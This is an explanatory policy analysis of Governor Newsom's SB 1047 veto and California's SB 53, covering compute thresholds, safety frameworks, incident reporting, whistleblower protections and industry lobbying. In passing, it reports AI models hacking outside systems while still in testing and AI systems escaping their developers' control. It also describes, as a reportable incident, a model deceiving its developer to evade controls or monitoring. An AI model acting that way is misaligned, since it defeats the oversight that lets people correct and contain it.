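Newsom's three factors make sense for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The decision matters to the applicant, the data are sensitive, and the bank can check whether its system rejects people unfairly. The developer of the underlying model could learn little about unfair rejections by testing the model before release, since they depend on the bank's data and rules. A rule on how models are used suits this kind of harm, which SB 1047 did not address.

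The attack on the power grid is different because the attacker's use of the model is low-risk by all three of Newsom's factors. The attacker rents or downloads a model and uses it on a laptop at home, not in the utility's control room, which is the high-risk environment. The model reads technical manuals and software code, not medical or financial records, and it makes no decision about anyone's job, loan or treatment.

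Neither criminal law nor a duty on the utility to improve its defences would reveal whether a model due for release next month will make such attacks much easier.

The factors also don't cover harm that a model causes before its developer deploys it. The models that hacked outside systems in July 2026 were still being tested.

Newsom's last argument for regulating by use was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, but the bill placed no duties on particular functions. A company that used someone else's covered model to write greeting cards would have had no obligations under the bill, and the cards would have created no extra work for the developer.

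Newsom had a better point about large models with a harmless purpose. A company that spent $150 million training a model solely to forecast the weather would have had to write a protocol, test for critical harms and pay for a yearly audit. The tests could have been brief, because reasonable care requires less when the risk is remote, but the company would still have had to pay for the audit and complete the paperwork.

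### A better argument for context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a more careful case than the veto message did for considering context. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it.

Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can be an ordinary message about a deadline at work. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model may never see. To make its model refuse every such request, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the filters that email providers run.

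Attacks on infrastructure raise the same difficulty. A utility's security engineer and an attacker may both ask a model, in the same words, to find flaws in the same control software. If the model refuses both, the engineer cannot fix a flaw that the attacker may find some other way.

This objection is strong against a law that relies on refusals but weaker against SB 1047, which left the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look beyond a single request to see who opened the account and what else that customer has asked for. It can also limit its strongest tools for finding software flaws to customers whose identity it has checked. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so the lack of context is a bigger problem for open-weight models.

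Capability also matters in every context. If a model cannot find the flaw, it helps neither the attacker nor the engineer. A test before release therefore gives useful information, even though it cannot predict how much harm people will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a version of this. They wanted adversarial testing of models, known as red-teaming, to give defenders early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. A duty to test models and report the results would fit their argument well, but SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk fits it badly, because the developer would have had to judge the risk before anyone knew how people would use the model.

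Legislators can regulate both models and uses. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. If Newsom's only worry had been that SB 1047 neglected high-risk settings, he could have signed it and asked for a second bill.

### Should computing power decide who has duties?

Newsom's doubts about computing power are a separate matter, since a legislature can regulate developers without using a compute threshold. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, gave technical reasons for similar doubts in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024.

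Hooker argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer models often outperform much larger, older ones because their developers have better data and training methods. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it reason in steps or use other software, which adds nothing to the computing power counted for training. She preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk.

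Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defended a limited use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that computing power is a crude measure of danger and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, and an outsider can check the estimate. More computing power also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the risk more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

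The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Hooker's objection is strongest against laws that treat the threshold as a measure of danger. SB 1047 used the threshold partly as a filter to determine which developers had to test their models. Whether they could release those models then depended on the remaining risk. But the protocol and yearly audits were compulsory even if the tests found nothing.

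It would have been more practical to let developers claim an exemption for harmless models after testing, rather than before training as in the spring version. This would have followed Heim and Koessler's idea more closely and spared the weather forecaster most of the later paperwork.

### The evidence of 2026

A first filter needs to catch all of the most capable models. It can also pick out some harmless ones, because a closer look will clear them. By the end of 2026, a threshold of 10^26 operations was missing some of the most capable models.

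Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement was about most Claude models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

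The figure includes later training, which matters because the two bills count that training differently. SB 53 adds together the computing power used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 1047 referred only to the computing power used to train a model, and had a separate clause for fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

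The difference could decide a close case. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and SB 53 clearly covers the model. Under SB 1047, a court would probably have added the two stages, since both are training. But the developer could have argued that the second stage was fine-tuning of a model the bill did not yet cover, and that the fine-tuning clause therefore did not apply.

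Most Claude models of 2026 are below the threshold under either method, so they would not have been covered models under SB 1047 and are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic can still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained a larger model, but the law's duties to report on each new frontier model don't cover the smaller ones.

SB 1047 would have been harder to fix. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the operations threshold but not the dollar figures. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations costs $60 million. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the $100 million cost test would still have excluded that model. The agency therefore could not have kept covering frontier models if their training costs fell below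 $100 million.

SB 53 has no such cost test for models, but the state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power meets all three criteria well, so the department may prefer lowering the threshold to adopting a different measure.

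Analysts had foreseen the problem. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from China's DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable American models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a fixed threshold would miss powerful new models while still covering old, inefficient ones. It said the efficiency of algorithms had often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 would have needed about a third as many by December 2026.

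Newsom was therefore right to distrust the threshold, though not quite for the reason he gave. He warned about small, specialised models, but Claude and DeepSeek's models are large, general-purpose systems. The fact that they fall below the threshold doesn't support regulating uses instead, since an attacker can misuse them in the same way as a model above it.

### What could replace the threshold?

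Lowering the threshold is the simplest repair, but it could burden smaller developers. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, raised this objection in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, arguing that it could help the richest laboratories, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said leading models used about 10^27 operations, 100 times as many. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than a tenth of the 10^27 Sacks cited, which undermined his comparison.

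Whether Sacks's worry about small developers is justified depends on what the law would require of them. A company that can afford $10 million for 10^25 operations, at one dollar per 10^18, might tolerate having to run a set of tests and report the results. SB 1047's full set of protocols, audits and shutdown plans would burden it much more.

A second possibility is to regulate companies by their total spending, as Carnegie had proposed. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At the price used above, $10 billion would buy 100 training runs of 10^26 operations. Much of the money presumably went on serving customers and on experiments, but a rule based on total spending would cover a company of that size even if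 its individual training runs were small. However, it would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

AI companies have discussed a third measure for their own use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. One obvious gap is that loss does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning.

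All three alternatives keep the duty on the developer, and all become harder to apply as training gets cheaper. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters could produce dangerous models. Cheaper training would also eventually weaken a state law that covers only a few rich companies, and would make defences such as better-protected utilities more important.

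### Was there too little evidence to act?

Newsom based his veto on more than the choice between models and uses. He also wanted rules to follow "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning a study of what models can do and how fast they are improving. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and California's studies of threats to its infrastructure.

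Newsom had reason to ask for more evidence in 2024, since nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26 operations. But much of that evidence could come only from the developers, who had access to new models before anyone else. By vetoing a bill that would have made them test those models, he gave up one way of getting the information he said he needed.

Newsom had a stronger case against the parts of the bill that went beyond testing. The state could have required tests and published results for a few years, then decided whether to add liability and a ban on unreasonable risks. After the veto, he set up a working group in line with his request for evidence. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on empirical research, historical cases and simulations to propose a framework for legislators.

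### How much did Newsom take from the opponents?

The table compares the main reasons in the industry's and investors' letters with Newsom's message.

| Reason in the letters | Who argued it | Newsom's position |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate high-risk uses instead of models | Trade associations, Engine | Largely adopted |
| Punish people who misuse AI | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, NetChoice | Adopted, but together with safety protocols |
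| A compute threshold is a poor guide to danger | California Chamber of Commerce | Adopted |
| The federal government should act instead | OpenAI | Rejected |
| Catastrophic harms are only theoretical | NetChoice | Rejected, though he asked for more evidence |
| Wait for agreed standards | Meta, Lofgren | Partly adopted |
| Companies will leave California | OpenAI | Not mentioned, apart from a general concern for innovation |
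| The bill will deter open-weight models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Engine | Not mentioned |

Newsom's position was closest to the trade associations'. He agreed with them about what to regulate but rejected OpenAI's central argument about which level of government should regulate. His view on misuse was milder than the investors'.

Surprisingly, Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open-weight models. On 17 September 2024, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he had said he worried that the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. That objection was more specific than anything in the veto message and had more support in the bill's text.

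### Lobbying and motive

Trade associations, investors and eight members of Congress from the governor's own party openly lobbied him by letter to veto the bill. Supporters of the bill wrote to him too. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* mentioned the Chamber of Commerce's campaign.

These letters are evidence of who tried to influence Newsom, and the table suggests that some of their arguments appealed to him, but neither establishes why he vetoed the bill. He may have agreed with the opponents before they wrote, or he may have wanted to protect the AI industry. He praised the industry at the start of his message, where he counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies as Californian. His rejection of OpenAI's main argument is some evidence against the idea that he just did what the largest companies wanted. But rejecting it did those companies little harm, because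 the veto gave them the result they had asked for.

Newsom's choice of adviser also invited suspicion. Fortune (2024) reported that he had picked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, to lead the work on new safeguards. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, saying it would harm American innovation. Her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, so she had a financial interest in California's AI rules. Her objection could still have been sincere, and her appointment alone does not show that Newsom wanted weak rules.

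In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for ignoring high-risk settings, but he promised only to work with legislators and experts on "the appropriate path forward", and left open whether it would include duties on developers. Fortune also reported that he wanted a future bill to deal only with AI in high-risk settings, but that limit is not in the message.

### Reactions, and Newsom's later proposals

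GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". His complaint was about who makes decisions that affect public safety. Newsom's argument that small models can be dangerous does not address that complaint, because it is no reason to let the largest companies supervise themselves. Two years later, after the first hacks by AI models, Wiener told Pho he still thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

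By then, Newsom had started to move in the same direction. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links the order to alarm over AI systems that had escaped their developers' control.

The recommendations that followed on 18 November went beyond SB 1047 in several ways, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each developer to write its own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a model to be shut down immediately. It could also limit recursive self-improvement,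 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Standards for every AI company would answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. But the recommendations abandon the idea that regulation should depend mainly on how people use AI, because a developer would have to submit to testing while it was still training a model, before the model had any users.

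## What does SB 53 require, and what was left out?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain safety incidents to the state. Each developer decides most of what goes in its plan, and the law adds no liability for a catastrophe. Legislators drew on the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, but the final text gives outsiders few ways to check a company's claims.

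### What Newsom's experts advised

Fei-Fei Li led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. They took no position on any bill.

Newsom had wanted rules based on evidence. The working group replied that evidence includes sound predictions, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous harm. It also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and the company said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed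 them. The public knew much of this only because the developers had chosen to publish it.

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It said the state should use developers' knowledge because they know the most about their models, but that other people should be able to check what developers say. It cited tobacco and oil companies that withheld damaging research as a warning, but did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

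The group wanted developers to disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release and effects on society. It cited a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects. It expected disclosure to be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

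But the group thought disclosure was not enough, because a developer can reveal only what it knows. It called risk assessment by third parties "essential", meaning people with no commercial ties to the developer rather than contractors. Many companies' terms of service let them ban or sue independent researchers who look for safety flaws, so the group favoured a legal safe harbour for such research.

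The group also pointed out a gap in whistleblower law. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The group suggested that legislators consider wider protection. It was less definite about covering contractors, which it said would improve accountability but cost companies more.

The group advised against basing thresholds on computing power alone, except perhaps as a first filter. It also warned against general measures of a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. It was more hopeful about thresholds based on test results or a model's effects on society, but did not think either was ready to use.

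Nearly all of this advice concerns developers. Some commenters on the draft wanted California to regulate particular uses of AI. The group listed this suggestion among the topics outside its scope but did not reject it. It accepted that context matters, remarking that a knife is more worrying on a playground, and thought existing agencies could deal with some of the harms. But it never proposed replacing rules on developers with rules on uses, and it wanted oversight of models that a company uses only internally, which rules on customers could not provide.

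### Which developers SB 53 covers

Wiener's bill originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure duties in July 2025, after the report came out. The provisions below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company cannot avoid the fuller duties of large developers by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

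The working group had warned against measures like the revenue test, and the trade associations quoted that warning to legislators. They were partly right. The group worried that such measures would catch big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI, but SB 53 avoids this because a company must also meet the computing test. The group's other worry, about small companies with powerful models, still applies. A startup could raise $5 billion from investors and train a frontier model, but it would have only the lighter duties until it had enough revenue.

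### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
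- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The second item leaves out the most familiar version of the power grid attack. If an attacker uses a model to write the code, then checks it and launches the attack, a human has supervised the work, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition even if it does $2 billion of damage. An attack that the model ran on its own would count. SB 1047 covered both cases, with a damage threshold of $500 million. SB 53 does not clearly require developers to test whether their models can give a human attacker this kind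 of help, though Google was already doing so when the working group wrote its report.

### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, whether and how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

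SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safety measures in a developer's framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend two weeks testing whether a new model can attack industrial control systems on its own. If it skips the test, it breaks the law. If it had promised only a brief questionnaire, it could run the questionnaire, release the model and comply. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued in court that a questionnaire was not reasonable care.

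This gives developers a reason to promise less. The trade associations had objected in July that a company should not be tied to a safeguard just because it appeared in a published plan, especially if a better one came along. The worry is fair, but a developer that finds a better safeguard can change its framework and explain why. It can also weaken its framework this way, and the main deterrent then is that customers, journalists and competitors will see the change.

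### Reports on new models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the model card or system card that many companies already publish with a new model.

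A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Large frontier developers must therefore also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

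Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the full version, but SB 53 does not, so the state would presumably have to seek it in a lawsuit.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

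### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
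- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these incidents can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If foreign hackers steal the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft unless someone dies or is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. If the developer reports the theft only after someone has used the stolen model to cause harm, the report comes too late to prevent the first attack.

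### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling, or punish them for telling, the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The ban covers contracts that prevent such reports, which would rule out some uses of the agreements that Saunders and Kokotajlo described at OpenAI. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

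If a covered employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Under SB 53, a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe is possible can report the danger before any harm occurs. A later San Francisco Public Press article on whistleblowers misread the law in reporting that it mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law do require harm, but that list helps determine which employees are protected, not what they may report.

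The newspaper's other criticism, that the law covers too few people, is much stronger. A contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour is not a covered employee, and neither is a product engineer who happens to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law does protect the engineer for reporting illegal conduct, which now includes a breach of the company's own framework, but not for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law. For most staff, the result is close to what Anthropic requested in 2024, when it wanted SB 1047 to protect only reports of false statements and breaches of the safety protocol.

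### Penalties and CalCompute

A large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The law does not specify whether a failure that lasts for weeks counts as one violation or many.

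Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

A developer that had published its documents, followed its framework and reported the incident on time would owe no penalty under SB 53 for a catastrophe, however many people died. The Public Press divided the maximum penalty by 50 victims to get a price of $20,000 per life, but the penalty is not a fine for causing a catastrophe.

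The law also sets up a group of 14 experts and representatives to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that SB 1047 had also included. This part depends on funding from the legislature. The group's plan is due by 1 January 2027.

### What legislators changed between July and September

The bill was at its strictest in late July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. One would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their safety plans and whether the plans were clear enough to judge. The committee compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. It chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

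By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), said they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of the audits among the changes. Reports that SB 53 requires audits from 2030 or allows penalties of $10 million describe earlier versions of the bill.

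Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. But his office would not say who had asked for particular edits, and the Senate Rules Committee released only letters, not direct communications with the senator. Where the final text matches a request in opponents' letters, the request is a likely but unproven cause.

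Several changes match a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups that the committee quoted in July:

- They objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention". The final text has neither, which explains why it seems to miss the attacker who uses a model as a tool.
- They did not want the Attorney General to decide which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations to the legislature instead.
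- They asked to use existing model cards with high-level summaries, and the law allows this. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, also attributed less detailed disclosure partly to the industry.
- They wanted the law to exclude publicly available information and cases where a model did not contribute materially to the harm. It excludes both.

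The groups asked for 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The July amendments would have allowed 30 days for the least serious violations, but the final law gives no time to correct violations.

Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which went further than the trade groups had asked in their July letter. In that letter, the groups said the protections could still cover too many people. They also objected to calling contractors "employees", but suggested a new term that would cover both. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had warned about insiders revealing trade secrets or using the protections unfairly.

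In July, the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups, borrowing the figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic. Legislators later raised it to $500 million, but these letters don't show why. The trade groups are unlikely to have asked for the increase, since they objected to judging developers by size at all. The letters also don't show who asked legislators to drop the audits.

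At least one late change strengthened the bill. The July version defined harm as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, questioned the casualty threshold at a hearing, and the final law lowers it to 50 while keeping the damage threshold the same.

SB 53 never included liability for catastrophes. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener publicized this when he announced the July amendments. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8.

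### SB 53 compared with SB 1047 and Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have combined public safety plans with liability after a catastrophe. The table compares it with both bills.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; some who fine-tune them | Developers that spend more than $100 million on training a model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
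| Content of the safety plan | Set by law, and had to meet the standard of reasonable care | Up to the developer | Ten subjects set by law, but no minimum standard |
| Liability after harm | State could recover uncapped damages for violations | Developer shares liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe | No new liability; existing negligence law still applies |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | No objection to the yearly audits then in the bill | None |
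| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Secure storage of a few copies instead of deletion of the weights | No duty |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent threat | Before harm, only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

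SB 53 adopts much of the first half of Anthropic's proposal. Companies must publish a plan and be honest about it, and the state can act if they ignore it. SB 53 omits the second half, the liability meant to make companies write good plans.

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 on violations that cause no harm. A large developer that reports an incident two weeks late can face a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, even if the delay harms nobody. SB 1047's percentage penalties would usually not have applied in such a case. For a violation that caused serious damage, however, a developer could have owed far more under SB 1047.

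SB 53 preserves existing rights to sue. After a blackout, a utility could still sue for negligence and might use the developer's own framework as evidence of what the company knew. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release he issued while Newsom was considering the bill, Senator Scott Wiener confirmed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

SB 53 still imposes duties on developers because they trained a large model, whatever their customers use it for, and some of those duties apply before a developer has any customers. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a different approach in Colorado, where a law required reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI influences important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Most other states had regulated particular uses, such as deepfakes in elections or AI in health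 insurance. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for not distinguishing between uses, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't distinguish between them either.

SB 53 changed how much the state could demand of a developer. In Governor Newsom's announcement that he had signed SB 53 (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Their cautious wording was justified, because SB 53 makes companies say whether they use independent evaluators but doesn't make them use any, and it gives outside researchers no safe harbour. California passed separate laws on AI audits in 2026. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", but the law doesn't require them to do so.

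## Which companies and investors accepted SB 53?

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked California to let companies comply by other means, then welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. Meta spoke well of the bill without endorsing it, and Google, Microsoft and xAI seem to have published no statement on it. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to rules on how companies develop AI, and several trade associations opposed the bill to the end.

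### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four days before the Assembly passed the bill. It had negotiated over the wording for weeks, according to The Verge's *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. By then legislators had removed the requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

Anthropic wanted a law partly because competition might lead companies to test less or disclose less as models became more powerful. It already published a safety framework, and it wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches, but they had all done so voluntarily. If every large developer had to publish a plan and follow it, none could gain an advantage by disclosing less.

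SB 53 achieves only part of this, because a company under pressure can still promise less testing as long as it publishes the weaker plan.

Anthropic preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to agree on one in time. Amodei had told Newsom the same in 2024. The company had also become more critical of SB 1047. Amodei had written that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Anthropic now complained of "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

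The announcement also listed three improvements that Anthropic wanted later. Anthropic worried that a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. It thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, though legislators had just removed a similar power from the bill.

The list does not include liability, although Amodei had suggested it in 2024 because he doubted transparency alone would be enough. Anthropic may have thought Newsom would veto another liability bill, but it did not say so.

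### OpenAI's request for another way to comply

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written to Newsom on 11 August. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with California's requirements if it did either of two things:

- signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they are meeting the EU's AI Act
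- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for risks to national security.

Lehane's proposal would have exempted most of the companies that SB 53 was meant for. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that most other frontier developers had signed the Code, but Meta had not.

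If a developer signs the Code, promises in its safety framework to test whether a new model can attack industrial control systems, and then skips the test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. Under Lehane's proposal, signing the Code would have been enough to comply with California law, so the Attorney General would have had no case. EU officials might have acted under European law, but California could not have required them to.

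The state would also have lost its right to incident reports and to summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Californians would have learned less too because, as Transformer noted, the Code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. The request might even have covered SB 53's whistleblower protections, since Lehane wrote of "state requirements" without naming any exceptions.

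### Was OpenAI right about duplication?

Lehane argued that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. He said that if each government wrote its own version, developers would repeat the same work and might face conflicting rules. OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter on its website by warning that a patchwork of rules from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without making anyone safer. Lehane added that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws that their American competitors had to obey.

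A company that has to report one incident to several governments, each with its own form and deadline, has a reasonable complaint. But most of SB 53 requires little duplicate work. A developer can write one framework for both Europe and California, if it covers the ten subjects California requires, and can put its report on a new model in the model card it already publishes.

OpenAI also wanted the state to exempt startups from rules suited to large companies, and Lehane warned against a liability regime that might drive startups out of California. SB 53 had no such regime, and its revenue threshold already exempted startups from its more extensive requirements.

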